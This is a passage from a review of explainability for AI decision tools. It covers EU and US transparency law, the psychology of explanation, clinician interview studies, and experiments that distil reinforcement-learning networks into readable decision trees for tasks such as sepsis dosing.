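The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient would usually have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a sepsis dose. A factory worker might have the right in some cases, because Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating people's performance at work. A worker who only wants to know why the camera rejected a part would not have it.

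### When these duties begin

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

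It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that month for the Annex III rules without mentioning Article 86 separately. The amended Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone who asks for an explanation under Article 86 today can cite a right that is formally in force, but may struggle to show that it covers any system now in use, a problem that does not arise with the GDPR right.

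### Physicians who can check for themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets certain conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other conditions. The software must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

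The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets and applies this test. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The summary does not list a readable model as a requirement. According to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the same test applies to simple rules, statistical models and generative AI.

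An opaque model can therefore qualify in principle, but a general description of its development seems unlikely to let a physician review the basis for one dose. A nurse can check the ward tree's three questions against the patient's readings and disagree with a threshold, but learning which hospitals supplied the network's training data doesn't explain why it recommended calling the doctor. Interpretable models, or at least good explanations of single recommendations, thus make the test easier to meet, though it requires neither.

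Sepsis also raises the problem of time. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider how urgent a decision is, and how automated the software is, when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendation. So software could display all of its reasoning and still fail this test because the physician has no time to read it. This seems right to me logically as well as legally, since the physician couldn't review the reasoning before having to act.

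Software that fails the test counts as a device, and its maker generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. Congress in effect let a physician's ability to check the software replace the agency's own check. A program that reads chest X-rays can't get the exemption, however good its heatmaps are, because it analyses images. The test also depends on what the software is intended for, not on whether busy physicians actually review the basis for its recommendations.

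### Machines that can hurt people

European law regulates factory equipment mainly for safety. The Digital Omnibus defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system that stops a press when someone's hand is under it is a safety component. The preamble says that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. A camera that rejects scratched parts would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure could hurt someone. So the factory worker in the usual example has no right under these rules to know why the camera rejected a part.

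The Omnibus also means that the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, this change covers only machinery, and medical devices must still comply by August 2028. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on transparency and human oversight, and these must apply by the same date. Factory operators may then get something like Articles 13 and 14 through the machinery rules, but the Commission has not yet decided the wording.

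The European Union's machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), consist largely of health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must show its machine meets. One requires manufacturers, where relevant, to design machines with self-evolving behaviour so that operators get an understandable account of what the machine is about to do and why. A screen that reads "stopping, person in path" might be enough. Operators need that information to stay out of the way, and they can use it without seeing the policy that controls the machine.

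### Legislatures owe fewer reasons than agencies

An American agency that adopts a rule has to explain it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a regulator's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency that set a pollution limit because an opaque model recommended it would need to offer more than the model's output. It might meet this standard without making the model interpretable if it stated its goal clearly and gave good evidence that the model's recommendations achieve it.

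Congress has no comparable duty. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said it never requires a legislature to state its reasons for passing a statute. Courts uphold ordinary economic laws if any plausible reason could support them, even one that no lawmaker had in mind. Congress could therefore enact a tax schedule produced by an opaque program without explaining it. Courts demand a real justification only for certain laws, such as those that classify people by race.

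Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to give reasons for all its legal acts, including legislation, which is why EU laws open with long preambles. But the Court of Justice accepts a general account of the situation and the aims, and doesn't expect a reason for every technical choice. The Omnibus's preamble, for example, explains that the high-risk rules had to be delayed because the standards were late, but not why they should be delayed until December 2027 rather than October. A legislature that used an algorithm could probably meet the same duty by publishing the goal it had set. Article 296 also applies only to the EU's institutions, not to the national parliaments that set income tax.

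The other European rules don't add a duty to explain legislation. Annex III of the AI Act does not list the drafting of laws, and the GDPR's rights concern decisions about individuals. The philosophical case for public reasons is strongest for lawmakers, yet the law requires less explanation from them than from an agency or a credit company. Legislatures answer mainly to voters, who have to ask a politician if they want to know why the top tax rate is 41 percent.

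### Model cards and missing evidence

American rules on health records show how little these requirements rest on evidence that they help. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) runs a certification programme for the software that hospitals use to keep records. A developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software must also supply facts about the tool, often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these facts, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, what it should not be used for, and what data the developers trained and tested it on. Clinicians must have access to a plain-language version, if only through a link. A model card describes the tool as a whole, and doesn't explain any single prediction or let anyone follow how the policy works.

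ONC now proposes to abolish the model card requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would also remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. The proposal was not final as of August 2026, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers to leave their model cards in place.

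Model cards lack demonstrated utility, but that may only be because nobody has measured their effect. The same complaint applies to the European rules. The AI Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies transparency by citing deployers' duties and concerns about opaque and complex systems. These reasons show what legislators thought necessary, but they are not evidence that a physician who receives everything on the list will choose a better dose.

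## What people need from an explanation: psychology, interviews and surveys

Lawmakers who write transparency rules have to guess what a physician or a factory worker will do with the information. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people explain behaviour to one another. More recently, computer scientists have begun asking doctors and engineers what they want to know about an algorithm. Most of this work concerns explanations of single decisions rather than whole policies.

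### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews the psychology and philosophy of explanation for computer scientists, who in Miller's view mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of the main findings is that people generally want to know why one thing happened instead of another, usually one they had expected. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer identifies a difference between the two.

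People often leave the foil unspoken, even though the answer depends on it. Take the ward tree's decision to call the doctor for the patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing. One nurse asks why they should call now, when an hour ago they were supposed to wait. The answer is that the patient's breathing rate has risen from 20 to 26. Another nurse asks why they should call for this patient and not for the one in the next bed, who is breathing just as fast and has the same oxygen reading. The answer is that this patient's blood pressure is below 100 and the neighbour's is 125. A feature attribution that gave breathing 60 percent of the credit and blood pressure 40 percent would not answer either question. With a short tree, each nurse can pick a comparison and read off the answer.

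People also don't expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and Miller reports that they find explanations with fewer causes more believable. This gives designers a reason to be brief, but also to be careful, since a short explanation may be convincing because of what it leaves out.

Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Most patients like this one get worse" is a poor explanation unless someone can add why. Explanation is also usually a conversation. In Miller's hypothetical example, someone asks a program why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, then how it counted the legs, and then how it knows that spiders have eight. A readable policy would let someone answer the first question but not the last, which is about the training data.

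Miller deliberately limited the review to everyday explanations of particular events, so it supports explaining single decisions more directly than it supports publishing whole policies. But the two are connected because, according to the psychologist Fritz Heider, people look for explanations to form a stable picture of someone or something, which they use to predict what will happen next. A nurse who hears enough explanations of single alerts may piece together the policy behind them, or a mistaken version of it.

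The review describes what people find satisfying in an explanation, which is not always what they need to catch a mistake. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act. Such an explanation could mislead a physician who is trying to decide whether a dose is wrong.

### Explanations that suit the task

Cognitive fit theory came out of a dispute about whether people make better decisions with tables or with graphs. According to the theory, tables suit tasks that need exact values, and graphs suit tasks that need a comparison or a trend. Bačić and Henry (2018) explain in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* that people can use a display directly if it emphasises the kind of information the task requires. Otherwise, they first have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort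 and is supposed to make them slower and less accurate.

A nurse who wants to know whether a patient is getting worse could use a line graph of the patient's breathing rate over the past eight hours. A nurse setting up a drug pump needs the dose as a number. An alert that reads "respiratory rate, contribution 0.31" suits neither task, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the theory on 128 business students, who did markedly better on tasks involving exact values when the display matched the task. Bačić and Henry later counted more than 50 papers on the theory, a number of which failed to support it or contradicted each other. In their own experiment, with 68 people, a good match reduced mental effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. The accuracy result is hard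 to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that less effort leads to better answers. Saving a few seconds could still matter in intensive care, however.

Researchers have since applied the theory to AI. *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies* (Wang, Dai and Jin, 2026) reports that example-based explanations helped people more with decisions, while feature-based explanations helped more with creative tasks. If that holds up, a physician choosing a dose might learn more from similar past patients than from a list of factors.

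"Fit" can also mean that an explanation matches the way the user already thinks. In an experiment on detecting deception, *User acceptance of knowledge based system recommendations* found that such explanations influenced people more. This kind of fit is more worrying, because a physician who has misread a case could be most easily persuaded by an explanation that makes the same mistake.

### Explanations that people can check

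Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, you have to believe it or solve the maze yourself. If the program draws the path, you can trace it with a finger in a few seconds. (The check works in one direction only, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out.)

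A factory camera can give an explanation of this kind by marking a spot on the picture when it rejects a metal part. The worker checks that spot under a magnifier, and a crack there confirms that the part is defective. If there is no crack there, the part could still be cracked somewhere else. Even a worker who had the camera's entire policy on paper would have to look at the part to know whether it was cracked.

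Even a bad adviser can be useful if people can check its advice. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80 percent of the time, with help from a program that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can always tell when the program is right, and otherwise works out the answer alone, their accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

which is better than either could do alone. Without a way to check, the person's best option is to ignore the program and stay at 80 percent.

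Most explanations don't let people do this. A feature attribution describes which inputs mattered to the model, but the model can weigh sensible inputs and still be wrong. Sometimes an explanation reveals an obvious flaw, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the doctor still has to read the scan from scratch.

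Unlike Rudin, Fok and Weld conclude that for one isolated decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. A path shown through a maze is just as useful if the program found it some other way. This seems right for mazes and cracked parts, but it helps the physician little with a sepsis dose, which is hard to check. Fok and Weld accept that the answers to most tasks can't easily be checked, whatever the explanation.

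When people can't check a program's answer, Fok and Weld would have them rely on whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the program. To do that, a physician needs to know how often the tool is wrong and with which patients. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. They don't need to know how the camera calculates exposure to do this.

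To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain, and in three it was unclear whether the explanation caused the gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so the evidence would be more convincing if the account also predicted the results of new experiments. The account covers only advice on single decisions. It leaves out auditing and debugging, where reading a whole policy would help most and where Fok and Weld think explanations may be more useful.

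### Two explanations of the same alert

For some years, researchers have been asking clinicians what they want from explanations. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) tried to turn clinicians' needs into technical requirements for explanations. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. They wrote that people need more than accurate predictions to work well with such a tool. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) asked 12 health professionals and four students how to introduce AI and its explanations to people without technical training.

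Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when explanations conflict. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists of the three factors that supposedly contributed most to the alert, each produced by a different post-hoc method. For the first patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the second patient, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

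This bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. They said they would assess the patient themselves anyway, and a few pointed out that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same decision. Six of the 14 expressed more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. An alert only tells staff which patient to look at, and they can check it at the bedside. One senior doctor would trust the system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. So clinicians may worry much more about a policy that sets sepsis doses, the usual example for interpretable policies, than they did about these alerts.

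Rahman and colleagues chose only cases in which the alert was correct. The interviews therefore can't tell us whether two conflicting lists would have helped anyone recognise a false alarm, or would just have let them pick the list they liked. One doctor preferred a list because it "fits with my ground truth", which is a reason to find it plausible but not a reason to think that it described the model. (How often such methods disagree, and which of them are faithful, is a question for tests on the models themselves.)

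The study concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians get used to it. This is a plausible forecast, but the study could not observe it, because none of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven decision support tool. Eleven had used other decision support tools, and three had used no computer-based tools of this kind.

### A phobia that the psychologists missed

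Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. During the interviews, the psychologists tried out a neural network that uses patients' questionnaires to estimate whether they need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. They could select any of the four treatments and see which answers counted for and against it. This is close to the kind of contrast Miller describes, because a psychologist who had expected depression could see which answers counted against it.

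One of the invented patients was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists found the case hard to judge because they usually go by total questionnaire scores, and this patient's were all low. The network predicted a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer in which the patient had reported one. One psychologist had missed that answer ("Oh, didn't see that").

This is a good example of Fok and Weld's argument. The explanation directed the psychologists to an answer they could look up in the record, so they could see that the network's prediction was reasonable without trusting the network or understanding its calculations. However, one of them noticed the phobia from the prediction alone. A tool that displayed only "specific phobia" might have led the others to check the record again too, and interviews with five people can't settle how much the explanation added.

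The five were also receptive, as four were already experimenting with generative AI in their private lives. Kelly had introduced the network in an earlier paper, so the interviews were not an independent test of it.

### Factories and parliaments

Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) is based on interviews with 36 people about AI in manufacturing. Twenty-one of them worked for Siemens, which sells AI software to factories and has an interest in the answers. The participants included 11 data scientists, eight managers, three salespeople and two service technicians, but the list of roles includes no machine operators. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people who build and sell industrial AI think factories need than of what a factory worker wants to know when a part is rejected.

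The white paper concludes that explanations help at every stage, from collecting data to maintenance. But even in this group, some data scientists saw limited use for explanations and preferred to concentrate on performance, and one participant thought that certifying a system did not require understanding the AI.

Recent surveys of lawmakers show more about how much they use AI than about what they need to understand about it. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in the United States, and 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. For its *45th Bi-annual Report*, COSAC, the conference of the European affairs committees of the European Union's national parliaments, asked those parliaments about their use of AI tools. Zambia's National Assembly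 surveyed all its members and staff and found that their knowledge of AI was uneven and that many knew little about how to govern it, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

Asking a chatbot for background on a bill is very different from voting on a tax schedule that an algorithm designed, because an official can check the background against other sources much more easily than the schedule. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, published an article arguing that explainability is central to the use of AI in parliaments. That may well be true, but it is the view of academics rather than lawmakers, and the surveys of AI use are not evidence for or against it.

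### What professionals asked to know

Professionals ask for several different things when they ask for explanations, and most of their requests are not requests for an interpretable policy.

Some people want reasons for a particular output. Siemens' service technicians wanted the root causes of alarms. The Australian clinicians wanted reasons in complex cases, such as a pneumonia that might be another lung disease, but saw little need for them in routine matters like allocating beds. The Danish psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against a diagnosis, but one complained that the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". They could see that a fact about the patient had raised the probability of a diagnosis, but not how it related to the illness. This complaint fits Miller's review, according to which statistical associations make unsatisfying explanations.

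Professionals do want probabilities to help them decide how much to rely on the output. Six of the Australians wanted to know how certain the system's predictions were or whether they might be biased. In Denmark, the psychologists paid most attention to plots that showed how probable each diagnosis was and how uncertain that estimate was. One said that if the plots overlapped too much, the whole team would need to review the case. But a confidence figure for one patient is only the model's estimate, and it can be high even when the prediction is wrong. To judge how far to trust it, a physician also needs to know how often the system has been wrong about similar patients.

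Others, including nine of the Australians, asked for evidence that the tool works. One doctor said that a system that always did better than all the clinicians in a hospital like theirs would be bound to win their trust more quickly. The Danish psychologists received no figures on the network's accuracy during the interviews, and some made clear that they would want them. This request concerns the tool as a whole, and a good trial would satisfy it even if nobody could read the policy.

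Ten of the Australians wanted information they could act on, such as how a patient's breathing had changed over several hours. They already knew that patients who stay longer in hospital are at greater risk, so an alert that cited the length of stay didn't help them. Some also wanted suggestions about which tests to order. Even an accurate list of the factors behind an alert might not include any of this information.

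The domain experts in Siemens' account came closest to asking for an interpretable policy, as they were interested in a system's relevant components and overall logic. One Danish psychologist also liked being able to see how the model works, but said they would probably just look at the plots when screening patients and click further only if the result wasn't clear-cut.

Perhaps professionals rarely ask for interpretable policies because researchers seldom show them any. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical tools. More than 80 percent used post-hoc methods, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. People who have seen only heatmaps or rankings of factors are unlikely to ask for a decision tree with three questions.

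### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with it

None of these interviews shows that explanations improve decisions. People may prefer a format that doesn't help them. In Vessey and Galletta's study, students preferred tables to graphs, although the theory predicts that graphs are better for some tasks. Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the decision aids they want would not greatly affect how well they solve problems, and advised designers to study the task instead.

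People may also ask for explanations and then not use them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with physicians and pharmacists in cancer care who generally favoured explanations. Some skipped the explanations when they had to decide, because reading them took time or seemed redundant. Others looked to them to confirm what they already thought.

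Many studies measure trust, which is easier to ask about than good judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that tested whether explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five, made no difference in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on how the explanations were designed. But more trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable. One of the Danish psychologists said, "I think I trust it more because I agree with it," and added that they and the network might both be wrong.

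Interviews are better evidence about whether professionals will accept a tool, and they can reveal problems that its designers missed. All five Danish psychologists objected that the network didn't use what patients had written in their own words, where the psychologists often found the most useful information. One asked whether the prediction took the risk of suicide into account, because the clinic can't treat people at high risk. Both concerns are about the whole policy, like the question of whether COMPAS takes the seriousness of a crime into account. To raise them, the psychologists only needed to know what information the network used, and didn't have to follow its calculations.

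## Tests on the models: what readable policies cost and whether explanations are true

Rudin argues against explained black boxes partly on the grounds that readable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones and that post-hoc explanations are sometimes false. Researchers can test both claims without asking anyone to use a model. To test the first, they run a readable policy and a neural network on the same task and compare the rewards. To test the second, they alter the model or its inputs and check whether the explanation fits what happens. The results on performance concern whole policies, while most of the results on explanations concern single outputs.

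### Copying a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning improves a neural network by adjusting each weight slightly in whichever direction raises the reward. This doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree. If a tree splits on whether blood pressure is below 100, changing the 100 to 99.9 will usually change no decisions, so the reward stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. The common workaround is distillation, which trains a network first and then fits a tree to imitate it.

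The simplest version records what the network does and fits a tree to the recordings, but small errors can add up. If the tree departs from the network in 1 percent of steps, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After a departure the tree may be in a state that the network never got into, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there. Researchers therefore collect examples from the states that the tree itself visits:

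1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network took.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) refined this procedure because some mistakes lose far more reward than others. Their method, VIPER, picks training examples in proportion to how much future reward the worst available action would lose. A state where that action would lose 10 points is picked 100 times as often as one where it would lose 0.1.

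They also constructed an example showing that how often a policy agrees with the network is a poor measure of how well it performs. In the example, a policy that disagrees with the network in a tiny share of states gets no reward, while one that disagrees often gets almost the maximum. So if a vendor reports that a tree matches its network 99 percent of the time, a hospital still needs to know what happens in the other 1 percent.

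VIPER's trees performed as well as the networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at two versions of the video game Pong. Some had hundreds of nodes, far too many to read, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. For a toy version of Pong, they used a program to search for a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball. It found one, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

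A hospital's engineers could similarly search for any combination of readings that makes a policy leave a patient with dangerously fast breathing waiting for an hour. That search would have found the flaw in the ward tree without anyone having to read it. Engineers therefore have a reason to want a policy in the form of a tree even when the tree is too big for a physician to read.

### Training a soft tree and then hardening it

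Silva and colleagues avoided imitation by making the tree itself adjustable. Each question in their tree, known as a differentiable decision tree, produces a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of inputs, β holds one weight for each input, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer switches. A result of 0.85 gives 85 percent of the weight to the "true" branch and 15 percent to the "false" branch. The tree's output now changes smoothly, so the usual training works. But such a tree is hard to follow, because every question mixes all the inputs and every case goes down every branch at once.

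To make the tree readable, Silva and colleagues harden it after training. For each question they keep only the input with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and force a yes-or-no answer. This can reverse the answer. Take an invented question with two inputs, where β = (0.6, 0.5), φ = 0.4 and α = 10, and a case where x = (0.2, 0.9):

- β·x = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.57
- α(β·x − φ) = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
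- μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7)) ≈ 0.85, which is mostly "true"

The first input has the larger weight, so the hardened question is whether it exceeds 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. It is only 0.2, so the answer is "false". Hardening removed the second input, which had supplied 0.45 of the 0.57.

Silva and colleagues measured the damage on four tasks. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better throughout.

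| Policy | Cart-pole (maximum 500) | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II mini-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Tree fitted to recorded decisions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |

Hardening barely reduced performance on cart-pole but ruined the policy for landing a spacecraft. In the wildfire task, where the policy steers drones towards two spreading fires, the hardened tree did much better than the network. Anyone reading that tree could notice that it never sends a drone south or east. This works because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter who read the tree would know not to use it on a fire moving the other way, but could not learn this from the average reward.

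The cart-pole result was fragile. When Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) hardened their own soft trees in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, the cart-pole score fell from 500 to 128. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term "information loss" for this kind of gap between the policy researchers train and the one people end up using. Marton and colleagues measured the gap as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 count as large. Hardening produced 3.1, and distilling a network into a small tree produced 3.4.

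Their own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout. It uses yes-or-no answers to choose actions and treats them as smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. The gap disappears because the trained tree is the one that people use. But SYMPOL's trees still did worse than a network on lunar lander, scoring −57 against 241. They did better in simple grid worlds, where an agent walks around walls and lava, and beat the network in one of them.

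In one of the grid worlds, reading the whole policy also exposed a mistake. The goal was always in the same corner, and SYMPOL's tree reached it reliably. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, and nothing about the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents run by networks. Training with random positions fixed the problem. The case is encouraging, but the readers were the tree's own designers, and they had picked a grid world made to test for this mistake.

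### Forty thousand policies

Results on four or five tasks don't show whether readable policies usually perform much worse. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took networks that other researchers had trained on classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, and distilled them into about 40,000 smaller policies: linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees in which each test combines several inputs, and small neural networks.

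To compare different kinds of policies, they wrote each one as a plain computer program with no shortcuts. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a stand-in for how hard it is to follow one decision, and the program's size for how hard it is to read the whole policy. Trees did better than networks on time because each decision uses only one path through the tree. On size, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's warning about deep trees.

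No kind of policy offered the best trade-off on every task. A small network was best on lunar lander and a tree was best on Pong. On Pong, the more complex policies did worse, possibly because a simple policy is less likely to learn quirks of its training. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 variables. These results partly support Rudin's view that people often don't have to trade accuracy for readability, but someone has to check this for each task.

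Kohler and colleagues count lunar lander as solved at 200 points. Silva's comparison is less impressive by that standard, because neither the soft tree nor the network reached 100. A readable policy that matches a weak network may still be a bad policy, so it matters how hard the researchers tried to train the network.

The number of variables in the state was the best predictor of how easy a good policy was to follow. A sepsis policy that uses a few dozen readings is closer to Pong, with 20 variables, than to Seaquest, although patients are less predictable than the game. A factory camera produces many thousands of pixels, but a network can summarise images first. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compress Atari screens into 16 numbers and fit decision trees to those. They report that the trees generally outperformed linear models, but a question such as "is the seventh number above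 0.3?" wouldn't tell a factory worker why a part was rejected.

Measuring running time can't reveal this problem, because a computer compares the seventh number with 0.3 as quickly as it compares a blood pressure with 100.

### Smaller trees, and rules that choose between networks

If distilled trees are too big to read, researchers can prune them. Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, where each leaf is an endpoint that gives an action. Their best method counts how often the policy uses each part of the tree, removes the parts it uses least, and reruns the policy to check that the reward hasn't fallen too far.

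Some of the loss comes before any pruning. On a simulated two-legged walker, the network averaged 3,917 and the distilled tree 1,815. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the scores were 8,898 and 5,023. On one version of lunar lander, however, the tree scored higher than its network, 233 to 149. On another version, a tree with 1,024 leaves kept 90 percent of the network's reward, one with 126 leaves kept 62 percent, and one with 32 leaves kept 78 percent. The smallest tree may have done better than the middle one by chance, because scores varied so much between runs.

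A physician could study the 31 questions in a 32-leaf tree in an afternoon, but not at a bedside. Removing the least-used branches also seems risky in medicine. Rare conditions hardly affect the average reward, so the method could delete the branch for one.

Average reward can miss other problems too. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree with at most seven questions on any path, which balances a pole with near-perfect reliability. But the tree is limited to a fixed list of pushes, so it keeps switching abruptly between left and right, whereas a network would push smoothly. On a real machine, the jerking could cause severe wear, and the reward doesn't account for the cost of repairs.

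Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, make only the top level of a policy readable. In Seaquest, a few rules decide whether the submarine should surface, fight or rescue divers, and a separate neural network carries out each of these. One version says, roughly:

- If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
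- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
- Otherwise, fight.

An earlier system that used rules for every movement needed 16 rules and about 24 checks per decision, while this one needs four rules and three checks. The comparison makes the new system look simpler than it is, because its rules leave the steering to networks that nobody can read. Still, its scores were competitive with those of ordinary networks, and it rescued more divers, which is the game's stated purpose. A language model drafted the rules from the game manual, and people had to check and adjust them.

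This division may make sense for some real decisions. A physician could read the rule for when to start a drug even if a network set the exact dose. But the physician would then understand only the half of the policy that is probably easier to check. Emunds and colleagues also haven't tested whether people understand their agents.

### Learned policies for septic shock

Researchers can't test a learned sepsis policy thousands of times on patients, as they could in a game, so the main evidence for these policies comes from old hospital records. The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. It sorted patients into 750 groups by dozens of measurements and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended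 ones. A hospital could print the policy as a table with 750 rows, but a label such as "group 412" wouldn't mean anything to a physician.

To estimate how well a policy would have worked, researchers give extra weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Suppose doctors gave a drug early to 20 percent of patients of a certain kind, and the policy would give it early to all of them. The patients who got it early then count five times each. This works if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. If doctors gave the drug early to patients who looked stronger in a way nobody recorded, the policy will look better than it is because those patients were stronger.

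The number of patients whose treatment matches the policy also falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors have a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy on each of ten decisions, independently of the others, only about one patient in a thousand will have been treated as the policy recommends every time.

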